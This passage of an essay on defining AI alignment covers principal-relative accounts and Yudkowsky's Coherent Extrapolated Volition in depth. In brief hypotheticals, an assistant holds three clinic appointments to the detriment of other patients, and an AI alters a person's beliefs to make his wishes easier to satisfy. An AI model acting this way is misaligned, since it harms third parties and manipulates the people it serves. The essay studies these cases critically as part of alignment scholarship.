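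Agreeing on labels would not remove every conflict. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes three ideals called alignment: AI that does what its developers intend on tasks they can measure, deployed AI that meets an outside moral or social standard, and highly capable AI whose goals would not lead it to take over. It argues that developers sometimes can't pursue all three together.

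### Naming the parties

Both friendliness and outcome alignment are about what is good for "humans", but an action can be good for one person and bad for another. Korinek and Balwit therefore distinguish direct alignment, where a system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, from social alignment, where it takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The two differ over externalities, which are effects on people who did not agree to them and receive no compensation.

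One of their examples is much like the recommender that maximises clicks while its users grow more polarised. If the polarisation dismays Mark, who built the system, he gave it too narrow a goal and direct alignment has failed. If he doesn't mind and carries on, the same software with the same effects is directly aligned but not socially aligned.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* names four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. In its chapter on value alignment, Gabriel and Keeling call an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of these parties at the expense of the user or society. They also call it misaligned if it harms the user or society without benefiting anybody, for example by breaking down. They list no form of misalignment at the developer's expense. They say that an assistant whose strong privacy protection deprives a company of valuable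 data may be aligned but not commercially viable. They leave open whether avoiding all these failures makes an assistant aligned or only not misaligned.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) treats every claim of alignment as relative to some principal. LaCroix's principals are the people who build, run, use or profit from a system and the people it affects. A system can be aligned for one principal and misaligned for another, and LaCroix considers it incoherent to call a sufficiently complex system aligned without qualification. Aligning a system with "the values of humanity" won't work, because the more people we include, the fewer specific values they all share.

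LaCroix takes this framework from economics, where a principal delegates a task to an agent who may have different aims or know things the principal doesn't. On LaCroix's account, an alignment problem can arise when the AI's objective differs from the principal's true objective, or when one of them has information that the other lacks. The second condition seems too broad. If a gardener does excellent work while the family is abroad, being unable to check on him may leave them unsure whether to trust him, but it doesn't make him a worse gardener. LaCroix is more convincing in saying that a lack of information can lead even a well-meaning agent to do what the principal doesn't want, as it did when the assistant bought apples.

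### Three appointments

A hypothetical case shows how far these accounts let us judge whether an AI is aligned. Rosa asks her AI assistant to get her an appointment with a dermatologist. It books one at each of three clinics and holds all three until the last moment so that she can choose the most convenient. Rosa is delighted, but two other patients have to wait several weeks longer.

The 2001 definition of friendliness gives no clear answer, because the assistant has benefited one human and harmed two. Naming the parties makes an answer possible. The assistant is directly aligned with Rosa, and in LaCroix's terms it is aligned for her and misaligned for the other patients. In the four-party account, it has favoured the user over society, which is misalignment if the favour was disproportionate.

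Whether it was disproportionate depends on how we weigh the parties. Korinek and Balwit describe two standard ways of combining people's welfare into a single score. One adds everyone's welfare together, and the other looks only at the person who is worst off. Suppose the effects on the three patients are as follows:

| | One appointment booked | Three appointments booked |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 4 | 9 |
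| Second patient | 5 | 3 |
| Third patient | 5 | 3 |
| Total welfare | 14 | 15 |
| Welfare of the worst-off | 4 | 3 |

Booking three appointments gives the higher total, but it leaves the worst-off person with less. We could also add up welfare but give extra weight, $w$, to people who never agreed to the arrangement. Rosa gains 5 and the others lose 4 between them, so booking three is better only if $5 > 4w$, or $w < 1.25$. People who agree about every number in the table can still disagree about $w$.

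Korinek and Balwit don't expect society to agree on a complete ranking of outcomes. They call an AI socially aligned if its choices fit the rankings that people generally agree on. Nearly everyone would let Rosa book one appointment and stop her from booking three hundred. If society is divided over whether she may book three, the assistant can allow or refuse them without violating social alignment. Korinek and Balwit leave such conflicts to governance, but an assistant has to act before anyone has resolved them.

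Gabriel and Keeling leave the meaning of "disproportionately" to principles that come from a fair process. They also doubt that we should always settle such conflicts by weighing one person's benefit against another's harm, because people have rights. If patients have a right to an appointment in order of medical need, Rosa's convenience can't outweigh that right, however large the total benefit.

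*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) gives a more definite account of the relation between developers and users. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, undertakes to act in another person's interest and has discretion over matters that the other person can't adequately protect. Lange argues that developers of assistants that people rely on for months are fiduciaries, and so owe their users loyalty, care, good faith and candour. A developer can breach these duties without harming any user, so a system could meet the 2001 definition of friendliness while its developer wronged the people using it.

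These duties limit what a developer may do to Rosa for its own benefit, but they don't specify how it should treat patients competing with her for an appointment. If the two patients who had to wait use the same assistant as Rosa, its developer owes loyalty to all three. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work.

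## How coherent extrapolated volition specifies what humanity wants

The 2001 definition of friendliness did not specify what counts as good for humans when they disagree or are mistaken. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. He called this humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

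### From a target to a definition

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) specifies only a target for alignment. Shen and colleagues cite it among definitions of alignment, but a definition would also have to specify what must match that target and what counts as a match.

We could call an AI aligned if its actions never conflict with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), or only if it has the same goals as CEV. A spam filter could meet the first standard, but it can't meet the second if it has no goals. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022) uses the second standard when it describes an AI that "wants exactly what we extrapolated-want".

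In *Collective Volition*, a mailing-list message from June 2004, Yudkowsky (2004) asked for an even closer match, in which the AI treats its own decisions as an approximation to what extrapolated humankind would decide. He didn't want the AI to consult humanity's volition as data, or to have the separate goal of satisfying it. An AI with that goal might change people to make their wishes easier to satisfy, as happened to Bob when the AI turned him into a conspiracy theorist.

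Yudkowsky wrote that friendliness "isn't the hardest part of the problem". He divided the work into keeping an AI's goal stable while it rewrites itself, choosing something nice for it to do, and designing a framework for its goal that doesn't automatically wipe out humanity. He thought the last was the hardest and choosing something nice was the second hardest. For example, an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Its builders would fail this way no matter how well they understood what humanity wants. He compared describing friendliness to explaining why you want to fly to London, which is much easier than explaining how a Boeing 747 works.

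### Fred and the two boxes

CEV starts from the difference between what a person decides and what the person would choose with better information. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but his "volition" is to have box B.

Yudkowsky gives four reasons why handing over box A wouldn't really help Fred. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it. He would predictably wish later that he had chosen box B. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" and named box A only because he guessed the diamond was there. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for box B.

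These explanations agree in Fred's case, but they can conflict. Suppose box A contained a glass copy that Fred could never tell from a diamond. He would feel no disappointment or regret, but he would still have asked for box B if he had known the facts. CEV relies mainly on the last explanation, so under CEV a convincing fake would not give Fred what he wants.

Knowing Fred's volition doesn't settle how to help him. A friend could tell him where the diamond is, hand him box B, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time.

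Yudkowsky then asks Fred the much harder question of what a friendly AI's code should look like. In this version, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. He would need years of education to answer, and he might end up rejecting much of what his people believe. He might also write quite different programs depending on how those years went. But some of his present wishes already apply. He wouldn't want anyone to build an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips, even if he doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

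To work out Fred's volition, the AI needs a model of his mind, which might be a complete readout of his brain or something more approximate. It also needs whatever it knows that Fred doesn't, such as which box holds the diamond. A process that Yudkowsky calls the "dynamic" combines these inputs and produces an account of what Fred would want. Giving a process that name doesn't guarantee that its account is right. Yudkowsky points out that someone could apply the name to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and reads his wishes from the waving of its leaves.

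Ideally, the dynamic would predict what would happen if Fred gained new knowledge or sat and thought for a year, and how his opinions would change over fifty years of growing up. The AI would estimate the results without doing any of this to the real Fred. Yudkowsky wanted to pose a question of simple fact, whose answer the AI could approximate. He thought it would be hopeless to write such a process as an ordinary computer program, so he assumed people would teach it to a generally intelligent AI.

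### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky introduced three quantities to track the different ways an extrapolation can go wrong. He called the quantities ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more elegant.

*Spread* means that your volition is unpredictable, as when the best anyone can say is that you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* means that your volition contradicts itself, as when you wouldn't want a banana after getting one but would complain indignantly if you didn't get one. Someone might predict both reactions perfectly and still not know whether to bring you the banana.

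*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. Your actual decision is "ground zero". At a short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At a medium distance, you would need a long education and a lot of argument, after which the wish would seem obvious. At a long distance, the wish would be incomprehensible to you.

Yudkowsky didn't think people should extrapolate far when helping each other, because they predict each other too badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky thought others should accept his answer. But he thought superintelligent AI needed different precautions. He imagined a genie that warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, then grants it when Fred angrily orders it to stop arguing. Yudkowsky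 saw little moral difference between this and shooting Fred. On Christiano's definition, the genie could well count as aligned with Fred, because it may have been trying to do what he wanted.

### What each condition changes

Yudkowsky summarised CEV in a sentence he called poetic, then explained it clause by clause. The first four clauses describe how to improve a person's wishes, and the next two limit which of the results the AI acts on.

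**"Knew more"** corrects mistakes of fact, so it changes Fred's request from box A to box B. But if Fred refused even to consider that he might be wrong about the boxes, and would still be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty, Yudkowsky would call his volition on this point muddled.

**"Thought faster"** corrects poor reasoning. In Yudkowsky's example, someone plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, the same person would still want the banana but would prefer a simpler method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extends the clause to thinking with more neurons or computing power, though the results may be harder for the person's present self to understand.

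**"Were more the people we wished we were"** deals with conflicts between a person's own wishes. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that this reason is a rationalisation and that he actually hates Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. This hope would grow stronger over the years, and a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky therefore excludes the murder from Fred's medium-distance volition.

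The standard for improving Fred comes from his own wish to be better, not from a programmer's idea of a good person. Applying this standard can increase spread, because many later choices may depend on what kind of person Fred decides to become. It can also reduce spread, as in Yudkowsky's example of someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City but would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer.

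**"Had grown up farther together"** adds other people's influence to the prediction. Fred would argue with his neighbours and might come to see Steve differently as a result, so Yudkowsky didn't want the AI to predict who Fred would become if he made all his decisions alone. Yudkowsky wanted to include the social forces that make people kinder, but thought CEV might leave out others, such as the most appealing trash-talk television.

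**"Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges"** means the AI should leave options open when it can't predict what people will decide. If Fred is equally likely to end up wanting to farm or to go to sea, the AI shouldn't choose for him. Yudkowsky was mainly thinking of humanity as a whole, whose future may depend on decisions it hasn't made yet. *Advanced Intro to AI Alignment 2 What Values May an AI Learn* (2026) suggests a related check. There may be several reasonable ways to extrapolate Fred's wishes, so the AI could try them all and rely only on the wishes that appear in every result.

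**"Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere"** means that the AI must also consider what everyone else wants. Even if Fred's extrapolated wish is clear, the AI won't act on it for humanity if other people's wishes oppose it strongly enough. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, while people might never agree on the best pizza toppings. The AI should therefore protect people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own pizza. LessWrong quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that are coherent, not that those wishes always will be.

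The sentence's last two clauses apply people's extrapolated wishes to the extrapolation process itself, which may make CEV circular.

### Combining billions of volitions

Yudkowsky wrote that coherence increases when more people agree, when they feel more strongly and when their views are more settled. It decreases when more people disagree, but muddled opposition counts for less. So, unlike in a simple majority vote, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference held by 60%.

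He gave no formula, but a made-up one shows how this could work. Let each group's score be its percentage of humanity, multiplied by the strength and the clarity of its wish, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = \text{share} \times \text{strength} \times \text{clarity}$$

Suppose 60% of extrapolated humanity has a faint, rather confused wish to keep chimpanzees in cages, 10% firmly opposes it, and the rest don't care.

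| Group | Share | Strength | Clarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 60 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Against | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The minority wins by 10 to 9. But if we raise the majority's clarity from 0.5 to 0.6, its score becomes 10.8 and it wins. The result depends on how we measure strength and clarity, which Yudkowsky left open. Arbital takes a firmer position on a similar case, arguing that few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence existed, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it.

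Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to be conservative about "yes" and to "listen carefully for 'no'". Preventing one specific thing rules out far fewer futures than steering humanity into one specific future, so the AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Distance, muddle and spread should also weaken a positive wish faster than a warning.

He illustrated this with cheesecake. Suppose there is an 80% probability that our very distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, though perhaps not to fill people's lives with cheesecake now.

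Suppose that, in the made-up scoring system, the AI needs 40 points to promote something but only 10 to prevent something, and that the distant wish starts with 80 points. If distance cuts a positive wish to a quarter of its score and a warning to half, promoting cheesecake gets 20 points, which is too few, while protecting it gets 40, which is more than enough.

Yudkowsky had some reasons to expect agreement. Many disputes rest on mistakes of fact or bad reasoning, which the first two clauses would correct. Hatreds also tend to cancel out because different groups hate different people, while the wishes of people who loved everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. He had made a similar argument about selfishness and altruism in 2001.

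An alternative would be to extrapolate each person's volition separately and give each person the result. Yudkowsky rejected this as a starting point because nobody could undo it. A collective process could later switch to individual ones, but separate individual processes couldn't rewrite the rules for how they interact. He also worried that an AI that extrapolated only a baby's own mind might turn the baby into something other than an ordinary adult, since a six-month-old has no plan to become one.

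The process starts from everyone now alive, and Arbital includes young children and tribes that have never heard of AI. The process leaves out animals and the dead, partly because living people's extrapolated wishes can still protect or include them if that turns out to be right. Including animals from the start could make a mistake permanent, since their extrapolated preferences might be very strange.

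### When there is no clear answer

The AI doesn't have to predict every person in detail. Yudkowsky suggested the AI might be 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show 78% to 82% of people agreeing on some proposal. That could be enough for what he called emergency first aid for humanity, even if the AI had little idea how any particular person would vote.

If spread and muddle still make the result too chaotic, Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to leave the question pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way, but never to guess. If humanity's volition as a whole is too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should "fail visibly and safely".

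Yudkowsky allowed the AI a limited search for a version of the extrapolation that produces agreement. It could vary how far it extrapolates and try a second order for the steps. If neither change produced agreement, it should conclude that humanity doesn't want anything in this sense. Trying every possible version until one gave an answer would force agreement where none existed.

Even a clear answer might be terrible if the programmers had made a mistake. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could veto it but not change it. He hadn't decided whether such a judge was necessary, and noted that even a good future might horrify a person from today, much as the year 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800.

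According to Arbital, by contrast, the AI should leave a question alone if people's volitions fail to cohere on it. If their volitions fail to cohere on everything, the programmers have probably chosen a silly way to extrapolate them. Arbital calls it implausible that there could be no way to help a large group of people, since one could at least give the starving ones pizza with a topping they like.

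Even someone with inconsistent preferences can be easy to help. Arbital gives the example of a person choosing pizza toppings who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No ranking fits these choices, but we could offer all three at once and see which one the person picks, or let them choose their own toppings and only make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. This example doesn't show that billions of people would agree on anything less obvious than avoiding poison.

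### A goal for the second AI

Two days after writing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that he had confused two uses of CEV. One was as a lasting arrangement for human life, which he called a "Nice Place to Live". The other was as an "initial dynamic", a first process for finding out what people want to run next. People might then replace it with a constitution, a legislature or a different kind of AI.

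If every large change needed overwhelming agreement, humanity might never escape the programmers' first attempt. Yudkowsky therefore moved the rules about coherence, including the one that lets 10% counter 60%, to the lasting arrangement. He would keep them in the initial dynamic only if they didn't make it too hard to change. He had changed his mind about only part of CEV, though some readers have taken this to mean that he disowned it within days. He also warned that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

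Arbital later narrowed the use of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). It describes CEV as a goal for an extremely advanced AI, to be used if its builders are extremely confident that they can align it with a complicated target. CEV might suit a project's second AI, but not its first. Even phrases like "know more" are complicated and depend on values, so the builders might first need an AI that could learn what they meant by them. CEV would still be useful before then, because people who disagree about values could agree in advance to use it later.

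The first AI should probably carry out limited tasks instead. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* explains that such a system can check with its users before and during a task and stop when the task is done. Describing how to cure cancer without killing patients is difficult, but it may be much easier than describing everything that matters. Yudkowsky adds in *Limited AGI* that such a system may need only limited powers. The main drawback is that its users will be continually tempted to misuse it. Yudkowsky still advises researchers to think first about a fully autonomous AI, because this reveals problems they might otherwise overlook, and then to see which of those problems a limited system avoids.

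Yudkowsky has since become more pessimistic. MIRI's 2022 essay calls CEV "far out of reach for our first try" at human-level AI. It calls the alternative, an AI that accepts correction, less unworkable than CEV but still lethally unworkable. In a 2023 note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky wrote that people of ordinary human intelligence probably shouldn't attempt CEV, even with a long time to think about it.

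These warnings concern whether anyone can build an AI that follows CEV, so they don't show that CEV is the wrong target. A bigger problem with defining alignment by CEV is that people no longer use the term for one fixed procedure. According to LessWrong, it often means what an idealised version of a single person would want. According to *Advanced Intro to AI Alignment 2 What Values May an AI Learn*, CEV is often a placeholder for whatever turns out to be the right indirect way to specify human values. If "aligned" means "aligned with CEV" in that sense, the definition is underspecified until someone works out that way.

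## Whether extrapolated volition is circular or indeterminate

Yudkowsky's one-sentence summary of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) ends with two clauses about the process itself: "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted". These clauses look circular because, to work out what Fred would want, the AI has to know how Fred would want it to do so, which is part of what it is trying to work out.

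### Climbing from the foothills

Yudkowsky tried to avoid circularity by putting the steps in order. Under the first clause, the AI works out whether Fred wants a particular desire, such as his hatred of Steve, to count towards his volition. It then works out what kind of AI that volition would choose. The second clause lets the process rewrite or replace itself. The programmers write a first version, and the AI runs it to find out which version people would prefer, then switches to that one.

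The first version must be definite enough for engineers to build and good enough to answer very complicated questions, because "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". It doesn't have to be the best version.

Someone suggested to Yudkowsky that the best wishes might be those of a few unusually wise people. He replied that the AI would first need a standard of wisdom, which it could get only from people as they are. You can't ask how you would define "flongy" if you were flongier, because nobody has said what the word means. But you can ask how you would define wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, then how that wiser self would define it, and so on, keeping track of the growing distance from the real you. He compared this to climbing a mountain from the foothills of your current self, with no skyhook to lift you to the top.

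In a 2013 comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky made a similar point using chess. A philosophy student tells a programmer to make the computer play "good moves", and explains that a good move is a wise one that won't later turn out to be bad. This doesn't help the programmer, who needs a test for winning positions that a computer can run, and can then look for moves that lead to them. Even if perfect play takes too much computing power, the programmer then knows what to approximate. Yudkowsky wanted CEV to provide a similar target for beneficial AI, by modelling how a person makes decisions and then changing the model in specified ways, such as replacing its false beliefs with true ones.

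### Two rules that judge each other

In a hypothetical case, an AI uses Fred's extrapolated volition to choose between two rules for extrapolating it. Rule A ignores any desire that Fred wishes he didn't have, while Rule B weights all his desires by strength. The programmers choose the starting rule. The AI works out which rule Fred would choose if extrapolated under that one, switches to the rule he would choose, and repeats the question.

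| Case | Extrapolated by A, Fred chooses | Extrapolated by B, Fred chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A, whichever rule comes first |
| 2 | A | B | Whichever rule comes first |
| 3 | B | A | The AI switches forever |

In the first case, rule A removes Fred's hatred of Steve, and he is glad to be rid of it. Under rule B he still hates Steve, but his wish to be a better person is stronger, so he chooses A. In the second case his hatred is the stronger desire, so under B he keeps B, which preserves the hatred. Both rules are then stable, so the result depends on which one the programmers start with.

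The third case is odder, but people do sometimes behave like this. Without his hatred, Fred is so calm that he thinks it would be dishonest to leave out any part of himself, so he chooses B. Choosing B brings the hatred back, which frightens him into choosing A.

Fred could also choose B under both rules, which is the first case with the letters swapped. If all four patterns were equally likely, there would be one stable answer half the time, two a quarter of the time and none a quarter of the time. With more than two rules, programmers may never reach a stable rule even if there is exactly one. If A leads Fred to choose A, B leads him to choose C, and C leads him to choose B, programmers who start with B will alternate between B and C and never reach A.

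The circle is therefore like the invented predicate G, which gave firm results for Socrates but not for Plato or Aristotle. It isn't harmful, because at each step the AI uses a rule it already has, and we can state that rule without using "aligned" or a synonym. But unlike the calculation of a power of a number, the AI's switching between rules may never end, and if it does, the final rule may depend on the starting one. CEV is underspecified until someone names the starting rule, and even then it may give no answer.

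Yudkowsky accepted much of this. He wrote that different satisfactory starting points might lead to different "self-consistent attractors", or all to roughly the same place. The AI could survey the possible end points and predict which one humane philosophers would think best. If several were good by their own standards, a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might determine which one humanity got, and he didn't mind which, provided it was a nice place to live.

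He did want to limit how much the programmers could choose. If they disliked the predicted result, they could switch the AI off and try another starting process, but only about three times. Choosing among three results gives them $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits of influence over the future, while choosing among sixteen would give them 4 bits. He thought searching through many processes for a result they liked would be gerrymandering.

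### Why stability proves little

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith doubts that a process's approval of itself means much. Anyone who could brainwash him into caring only about paperclips could probably also make him see the brainwashing as enlightenment. He writes that "self-ratification is too cheap". If so, the second case may be much more common than one in four, because people tend to approve of whatever made them who they are.

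We could instead judge the process by Fred's actual views about how to reflect, but he may have no settled view, or a mistaken one. Yudkowsky's procedure compromises by starting with the real Fred and letting improved versions of him revise the method. Carlsmith finds no natural stopping point for such compromises. For example, he asks why we should define a person's values by what ten copies of that person would conclude after a thousand years, rather than a hundred copies after a billion years.

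This is less of a problem for people building an AI, because they can stop when more checking no longer changes anything important. But if two stopping points give different wishes, an AI can match one set and not the other, so a definition of alignment has to specify which set counts.

### Ideal advisers

Philosophers had studied a similar idea for decades before Yudkowsky proposed CEV. On Peter Railton's account, a person's good is what an ideal version of that person, with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning, would want the actual person to want. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) examines this account in detail.

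Railton's theory relies on what the ideal self would advise the actual person to do, not on what the ideal self wants for itself, because the two have different needs. For example, someone going to the cinema should look up when the film starts, but a fully informed version of that person would not want to, because they would already know.

David Lewis's version, in *Dispositional theories of value* (1999), is about people in general. He proposes, roughly, that our values are whatever we would tend to value under ideal conditions. He lists questions that such a theory has to answer, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are, and CEV has to answer both too. Lewis also admits that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been valuable if people had been differently disposed.

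David Sobel and Connie Rosati objected in the 1990s that a fully informed self may be impossible. To compare two lives properly, the adviser would have to know what each is like for the person living it. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, explains why this is harder than comparing ice creams. A person can try licorice and peach without their preferences changing, but a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness require different sensibilities. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives might have no personality left to prefer one with.

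Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He adds that the objection doesn't apply if the adviser knows only as much as the actual person is capable of knowing. This helps the 2004 version of CEV somewhat, because that version gives less weight to wishes that are further from the real person. Arbital's later version is more vulnerable to the objection, because it asks what people would want if they knew everything a superintelligent AI knew and could consider all the arguments.

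### Why listen to a better-informed stranger?

Rosati also objects that the adviser may have no authority over the actual person. In Norlin's comparison, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of her would want her to.

In a more extreme example, Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who recommends filling the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines. Galaxy Joe thinks the patterns aren't conscious and can't explain their appeal to ordinary Joe, who would rather create a world of happy puppies. Galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a ridiculously severe mistake. Carlsmith doubts that there is a fact about which of them is right.

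CEV has a partial defence. Its AI should need much more agreement to follow an incomprehensible request from a distant self than to heed a warning from one. This would probably stop galaxy Joe from filling the world with lights. But his remark about the puppies is a warning, so it might still keep the ordinary Joe from getting what he wants.

According to Shemmer, Rosati concedes that we can give authority to a fully informed self if its standpoint addresses the concerns that led us to consult it. Rosati also argued that full-information theories identify a person with their current motives, and so can't handle questions about what kind of person to become. Beaulieu's thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that personal ideals are part of a person's motives. CEV uses ideals in this way when it extrapolates Fred's hope of becoming someone who hates nobody.

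Shemmer points out a circle in the theory of ideal advisers. The adviser needs some good will towards the actual person, or its advice might serve its own ends. But good will means wanting to promote someone's well-being, and well-being is what the theory is meant to define. CEV avoids this particular circle if it uses Fred's present wishes as the standard for a better Fred, though he may not wish for the better Fred to be kind to his former self.

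Yudkowsky wrote that CEV has "no moral authority" unless someone foolishly treats it as a god, and that he wouldn't be obliged to change his opinions to match it. This answers Rosati, but it means a person can understand what an AI aligned with CEV is doing and reasonably think it is wrong.

### From theories of value to CEV

Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, asked whether these objections also defeat CEV. They reasoned that extrapolating humanity might require at least partly extrapolating individuals, which would raise the same difficulties. They considered four objections from Sobel:

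- A person's ideal self would give different advice at different times, and it is unclear which advice to follow.
- If the ideal self lived each possible life in turn, forgetting the others, it might be unable to judge those lives fairly once its memories returned.
- Living so many lives and then remembering them all might drive it insane.
- Having known something close to perfection, it might conclude that the actual person would be better off dead.

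Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest a remedy adapted from Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament. The AI would simulate versions of a person from different starting times and along different paths, and some of them would vote and trade with one another. The versions could then reach a decision without any one of them having to live every life. They think this remedy avoids the first three objections but perhaps not the fourth.

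In the comments, Yudkowsky traced the fourth objection to the way people judge changes. They typically feel a loss about two to two and a half times as strongly as an equal gain. Suppose the ideal life is worth 100 and Fred's is worth 40. An ideal Fred who imagines dropping to 40 sees a loss of 60, which may feel like −120. An adviser that scores lives instead of changes would score Fred's life at 40 and consider it worth living and improving.

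Yudkowsky also doubted that living a life is always the best way to judge it. If he were a heroin addict, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want an AI to give him heroin for that reason. He would rather it judged possible lives by his current values. That protects him from addiction, but it might also prevent real discoveries. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist might call this brainwashing, while people who have read the novel say they finally understand life. If a person's values are whatever extrapolation produces, there is no independent fact about whether the extrapolated person should read it.

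A parliament also needs members and voting rules. Muehlhauser and Williamson note that if most of a person's possible lives would drive them mad, choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad". The programmers' choice of members and voting rules could therefore determine the outcome, just as their choice between A and B determined it for Fred.

Muehlhauser and Williamson defend CEV mainly by distinguishing it from theories of ideal advisers. Those theories explain what it is for something to be good for a person, so they need a plausible answer in every case. CEV is a method for finding out what is good for people accurately enough to build a decent AI, and a method can be useful despite some errors. This is a good defence of CEV as an engineering proposal, but it doesn't help anyone who defines "aligned" as "matching CEV". Under that definition, there is no separate standard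 for CEV to approximate, so it too needs a plausible answer in every case.

### How much agreement to expect

It would hardly matter which method of extrapolating people's wishes the programmers chose if nearly every reasonable method gave the same result. Philosophers have long worried that this won't happen. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls the failure of people's dispositions to converge a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's.

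*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, argues that present agreement is little evidence that people would still agree after long reflection. It compares reflection to walking. Two people who each walk 10 metres from the same spot end up at most 20 metres apart, but after 100 miles each they can be 200 miles apart. Most people have barely begun to reflect on their values, and they agree about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any aim. With better technology, a life designed for the most pleasure might look very different from one designed to satisfy the most preferences.

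People may also differ over how to reflect, including how much weight to give intuition and how far to move from their present views. Even if two people both decided to maximise happiness, they would still have to agree on which experiences were happiest, including experiences nobody has ever had.

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree closely enough to reach a future nearly as good as possible. CEV needs far less agreement to provide emergency first aid. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives some reason to expect that much agreement, arguing that our values depend on one another in ways that make them predictable. For example, we can infer that people would want to prevent a catastrophe nobody has mentioned, because it would destroy things they care about more fundamentally. This dependence makes it easier to predict what people would want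 given their fundamental values, but it doesn't show that those values would survive extrapolation.

Leibo and colleagues (2024) reject the search for a common core. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, they deny that people build their ethics on top of one, and they don't find CEV a very useful way to think about alignment. They discuss a story in Yudkowsky's essay in which al-Qaeda programmers consider what advice they would give an atheist building a superintelligence. The programmers can't tell him to follow the Qur'an, because he would ignore them. They advise him to extrapolate everyone's volition, and then they realise that they should do the same.

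In Yudkowsky's story, the two sides agree only on a procedure, and the terrorists still hope that everyone, on reflection, will see the light of Islam. Leibo and colleagues take the story to mean that the two sides discover a single extrapolated volition they agree on. But the story shows only how enemies might accept CEV before they know the result, not that they will both like the result.

*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo et al., 2025) objects to treating an imagined state of reflection as a truer guide than people's present, messy preferences. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the inconsistency of human values "not a bug, but a feature". Different values respond to different circumstances, which helps people cope with events that no amount of intelligence could have predicted.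 *Positive Alignment* (2026) doesn't assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint either, and aims for AI that serves many people with different goals.

These criticisms are strongest against the view that extrapolation will produce one complete set of values. CEV acts only where wishes cohere, so it could leave much of the variety alone. But if inconsistency is useful, an AI that removes it from its model of Fred may make the modeled Fred less well equipped for the world than the real one.

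*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) formally defends reflection without assuming that people will end up with the same values. It proves that, under broad conditions, a rational agent can expect to gain by refining its values before acting, provided that reflection takes little enough time and effort. Refinement can also turn a zero-sum conflict into one where both sides gain. For example, two cooks who want the last orange may discover that one needs only the juice and the other only the peel, so they can agree on how to divide it without agreeing about cooking.

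Moorhouse and MacAskill likewise think that trade between people with different values is more likely to lead to a very good future than full agreement. For example, one group might shape our galaxy while another takes the rest. Extrapolated people could perhaps choose a bargain like this as the successor to CEV, but somebody would still have to decide who takes part.

### Whose minds the AI extrapolates

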